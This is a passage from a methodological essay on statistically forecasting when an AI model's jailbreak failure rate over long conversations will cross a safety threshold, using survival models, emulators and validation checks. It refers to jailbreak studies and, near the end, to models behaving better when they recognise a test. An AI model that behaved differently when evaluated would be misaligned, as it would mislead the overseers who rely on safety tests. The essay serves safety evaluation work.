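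Ignoring this condition can cause large errors. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials, each at two follow-up times, in which the early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in no predictable direction. The direction of the error in $q$ is more predictable. According to *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), analysts who wrongly believe that follow-up was long enough will overestimate the cured share. For a language model, they would count too many conversations as permanently safe.

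The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of $S_u$. Jackson (2023), in *survextrap*, added a cured share to a model of head and neck cancer. This pulled the extrapolated death rates for years 20 to 40 towards those of the general population, although the data contained no evidence of a cure. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that a Beta distribution with an added share of unbreakable requests still fitted jailbreak data badly, because some requests succeeded almost every time and many others hardly ever did.

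With short conversations, a tester should therefore show the forecast for several values of $q$, such as 0%, 20% and 60%, instead of reporting a single estimate of $q$. Readers can then see how much the forecast depends on it.

### Allowing for a wrong curve

Even an average over families assumes that one of them is right. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term is meant for the case where none is. They used it for the gap between a simulator and reality, but a tester could add one to a failure curve:

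$$\operatorname{logit} p(t) = g(t;\theta) + \delta(t).$$

Here $g$ is the chosen curve with parameters $\theta$, and $\delta$ is a GP with mean zero that represents whatever $g$ gets wrong.

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what the term can and can't do, using a machine whose output would be 0.65 times the effort put in if there were no friction. Friction makes the true output $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. If an analyst ignores friction and fits a straight line to unlimited data for efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimated slope is 0.565, with no uncertainty. That line predicts an output of 3.39 at an effort of 6, where the true output is 3.00, and 11.3 at an effort of 20, where the true output is 6.5.

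Adding a discrepancy term $\delta$ made the predictions inside the range of the data accurate, and they improved with more data. More data didn't help outside that range, because for any slope there is some $\delta$ that makes the model fit perfectly, and the data can't separate the effects of the two. Far from the data, $\delta$ returns to zero and the prediction again comes from the fitted line. The intervals are wide there, and O'Hagan warns that they may still be too narrow.

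On a failure curve, the width of the forecast interval depends heavily on the standard deviation chosen for $\delta$. The logarithmic curve that crosses 50% at turn 169 has a slope of 0.49. If $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits near that crossing, the upper end of the 95% interval is around turn 1,200, even if the tester knows $\theta$ exactly. A tester could estimate that standard deviation from how far older models departed from their fitted curves, if any of those models' runs were long enough.

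O'Hagan got better results by building in the knowledge that friction has no effect at zero effort and an increasing effect after that. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how language models fail at turn 200.

### Cutting known curves short

A tester can find out how well all this works by hiding data from the forecaster:

1. Choose a cut that makes the test as hard as the real forecast. If the real data end at turn 50 and the question is about turn 250, cut the curves at turn 10 and forecast up to turn 50. The cut should be at a fixed turn, because stopping when the measured rate reaches, say, 30% tends to stop on a lucky high measurement.
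2. Cut every curve in the ensemble at that turn. If the training curves stay complete, the test only shows whether the emulator can finish a curve when it has seen others finish.
3. Leave out one model at a time, with all its settings and seeds. Fit the emulator to the other models, give it the start of the missing model's curves, and forecast their crossing times.
4. Compare the forecasts with the curves' later parts, and repeat the exercise with simpler methods.

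The share of true crossing times that fall inside the 95% intervals should be about 95%. Coverage alone isn't enough, since an interval from turn 11 to infinity would nearly always succeed, so the tester also needs the CRPS. The ordinary CRPS breaks down when a curve may never cross, but stopping the integral at the last turn $H$ solves this:

$$\int_0^H \bigl(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge t^*\}\bigr)^2\,dt.$$

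$F(t)$ is now the forecast probability of a crossing by turn $t$.

One baseline assumes that the failure rate stays at its last observed value, and it can be hard to beat. Suppose $H$ is 100 and an emulator gives a 60% chance of a crossing at turn 50 and a 40% chance of none. If the true crossing is at turn 60, the emulator scores 10 and the baseline 40. If the curve never crosses, the emulator scores 18 and the baseline a perfect 0. If every curve has one of these two outcomes, the emulator does better on average only when more than 37.5% of them cross.

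Another baseline is a two-parameter law, such as a straight line on the logit scale. Salmani and Lewis's published rates allow a rough version of the test, scored on the failure rate instead of the crossing time. For each of their six combinations of model and request, a logit line through the rates at depths 1 and 11 gives a forecast for depth 101. These forecasts are too high in all six cases, by an average of 25 percentage points. Assuming no change after depth 11 gives forecasts that are too low in all six, but by an average of only 19 points. This is a reason to be cautious about two-parameter curves, although a tester with rates at every depth from 1 to 11 could start the line after the bend and would probably do better.

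The third baseline is a survival model, for the cumulative failure rate. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a simple template. It follows AI agents for up to 20 steps and fits

$$\operatorname{logit} h_i(t) = \alpha_t + x_i^{\top}\beta,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a separate level for each step and $x_i$ describes the model and the experimental conditions. This works up to step 20 but has no $\alpha_{21}$. The Cox model that Talokar and colleagues fitted has the same limit, because its baseline hazard can take any value at each attempt. To forecast further, the tester has to assume a shape for the hazard, such as a constant or a Weibull curve, and so faces the same choice as everyone else.

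Validation should hold out whole models, because five runs of one model at different seeds tend to succeed or fail together. Thirty curves from six models are therefore closer to six tests than to 30. Even if all six models' crossing times fall inside their 95% intervals, the intervals could still be too narrow, since intervals that cover only 70% would do as well 12% of the time. With 20 models, that chance falls to less than 0.1%.

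### What the standard diagnostics miss

Engineers check an emulator by running the simulator at new inputs. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, set out the standard checks. The simplest divides each error by the emulator's standard deviation and looks for values beyond 2. Another counts how many outputs fall inside their intervals. A third, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account that errors at neighbouring inputs should be similar:

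$$D = (\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^{\top} V^{-1} (\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}).$$

$\mathbf{y}$ holds the new outputs, $\mathbf{m}$ the predictions and $V$ their covariance matrix. On average, $D$ should equal the number of new runs.

For example, suppose an emulator's errors at two neighbouring settings should have a correlation of 0.9. If one output is a standard deviation too high and the other a standard deviation too low, neither error is unusual alone. But $D$ is 20 when it should be about 2, so the emulator is wrong about how quickly the output changes.

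Bastos and O'Hagan found the same problem in a test with 20 training runs and 25 new ones. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 new outputs, about as many as expected, but the Mahalanobis distance was 70 when it should have been about 25. The likely cause was an overestimated length scale. Combining the two sets with five more runs gave a shorter length scale and reduced the conflict but didn't eliminate it.

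These checks can pass a poor emulator when the simulator is noisy. Baker, Challenor and Eames (2019), in *Diagnostics for Stochastic Emulators*, trained an emulator on 30 runs of a wavy function with random noise. The emulator treated the waves as noise and predicted nearly a straight line. It passed every standard check on 20 new runs, including the Mahalanobis distance, but its 95% interval for the function's average output excluded the true value 45% of the time. The checks did not detect this error because the emulator had overestimated the noise.

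Their solution is to repeat each new run several times and check the emulator against the averages, which are less noisy. A safety tester should do the same, because a crossing time depends on the average curve. If the validation runs have only 20 conversations each, an emulator could miss a bend in the curve and still pass the check.

Bastos and O'Hagan say that the new runs should cover the whole region where people will use the emulator, which is impossible when that region lies beyond every run. Passing all of these checks between turns 1 and 50 therefore provides no evidence about the emulator's accuracy at turn 200. The closest available substitute is to test forecasts on curves cut short at, say, turn 10, which assumes that curves behave after turn 50 much as they did after turn 10.

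### Changes that no ensemble contains

All of these tests also assume that the future resembles the ensemble, but developers often change their safeguards. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the assistants' replies became less toxic over time while the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same, and attributes the drop in toxicity to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A forecast based on the older versions would have put a crossing too early. Updates can also make models less safe, as may have happened between Franco's two Fable models.

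The same study found that real jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations, so most users weren't escalating. This is weak evidence about what a determined attacker would do after studying the new safeguards, and one such attacker can publish a method that others copy. An emulator trained on last year's attacks has no input that represents a method nobody had thought of at the time.

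Changing the judge alone can create or remove a crossing. Repeated sampling scored 100% under one judge and 50% under another in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, and about 42% in an informal manual review. It would therefore exceed a 60% limit under only one of the three measures.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If they behave better, every run in the ensemble will look too safe, and the forecast crossing will come later than the one in real use.

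A forecast should state which model version, attack and judge it applies to, and testers should take new measurements when any of these changes. Widening the interval by an arbitrary factor wouldn't deal with such changes.

### Acting on the early end

A forecast that puts no upper limit on the crossing time can still be useful, because most safety decisions depend on how soon the crossing might come. Iooss and Le Gratiet use 100 simulations of inspections for worn tubes in nuclear power plants to estimate the probability of detecting a flaw of a given size, and they report a one-sided 95% lower bound with the estimate. Relying on the lower bound protects an operator if the emulator overestimates that probability. For a failure curve, the cautious choice is the lower bound on the crossing time.

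Averaging three curves gave a 5% chance of a crossing by turn 44. Suppose the developer can cap the length of conversations, and an unnoticed crossing would be 20 times as bad as setting the cap too early. The developer should then set the cap where the probability reaches 5%, at about turn 44. If the crossing would be only three times as bad, the cap could be at about turn 86. Neither cap depends on whether the curve that levels off does so at 32% or 45%, or on whether the slowest crossing comes at turn 500 or turn 5,000.

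The early end of the forecast range still depends on which curve families are averaged. Adding a family in which the failure rate can jump would make that end earlier, but no amount of data from before the jump would show how much earlier. Conformal bounds don't require choosing a family, but they need calibration data from the same conditions, including some runs long enough to test the bound.

For these reasons, the early end works best as a deadline for the next measurement. A tester whose data stop at turn 30 can run some conversations to turn 44 and measure the rate there. If the axis is calendar time, the developer should schedule the next evaluation before the early date. If that isn't possible, the developer should plan as if the model will have crossed the threshold by that date.
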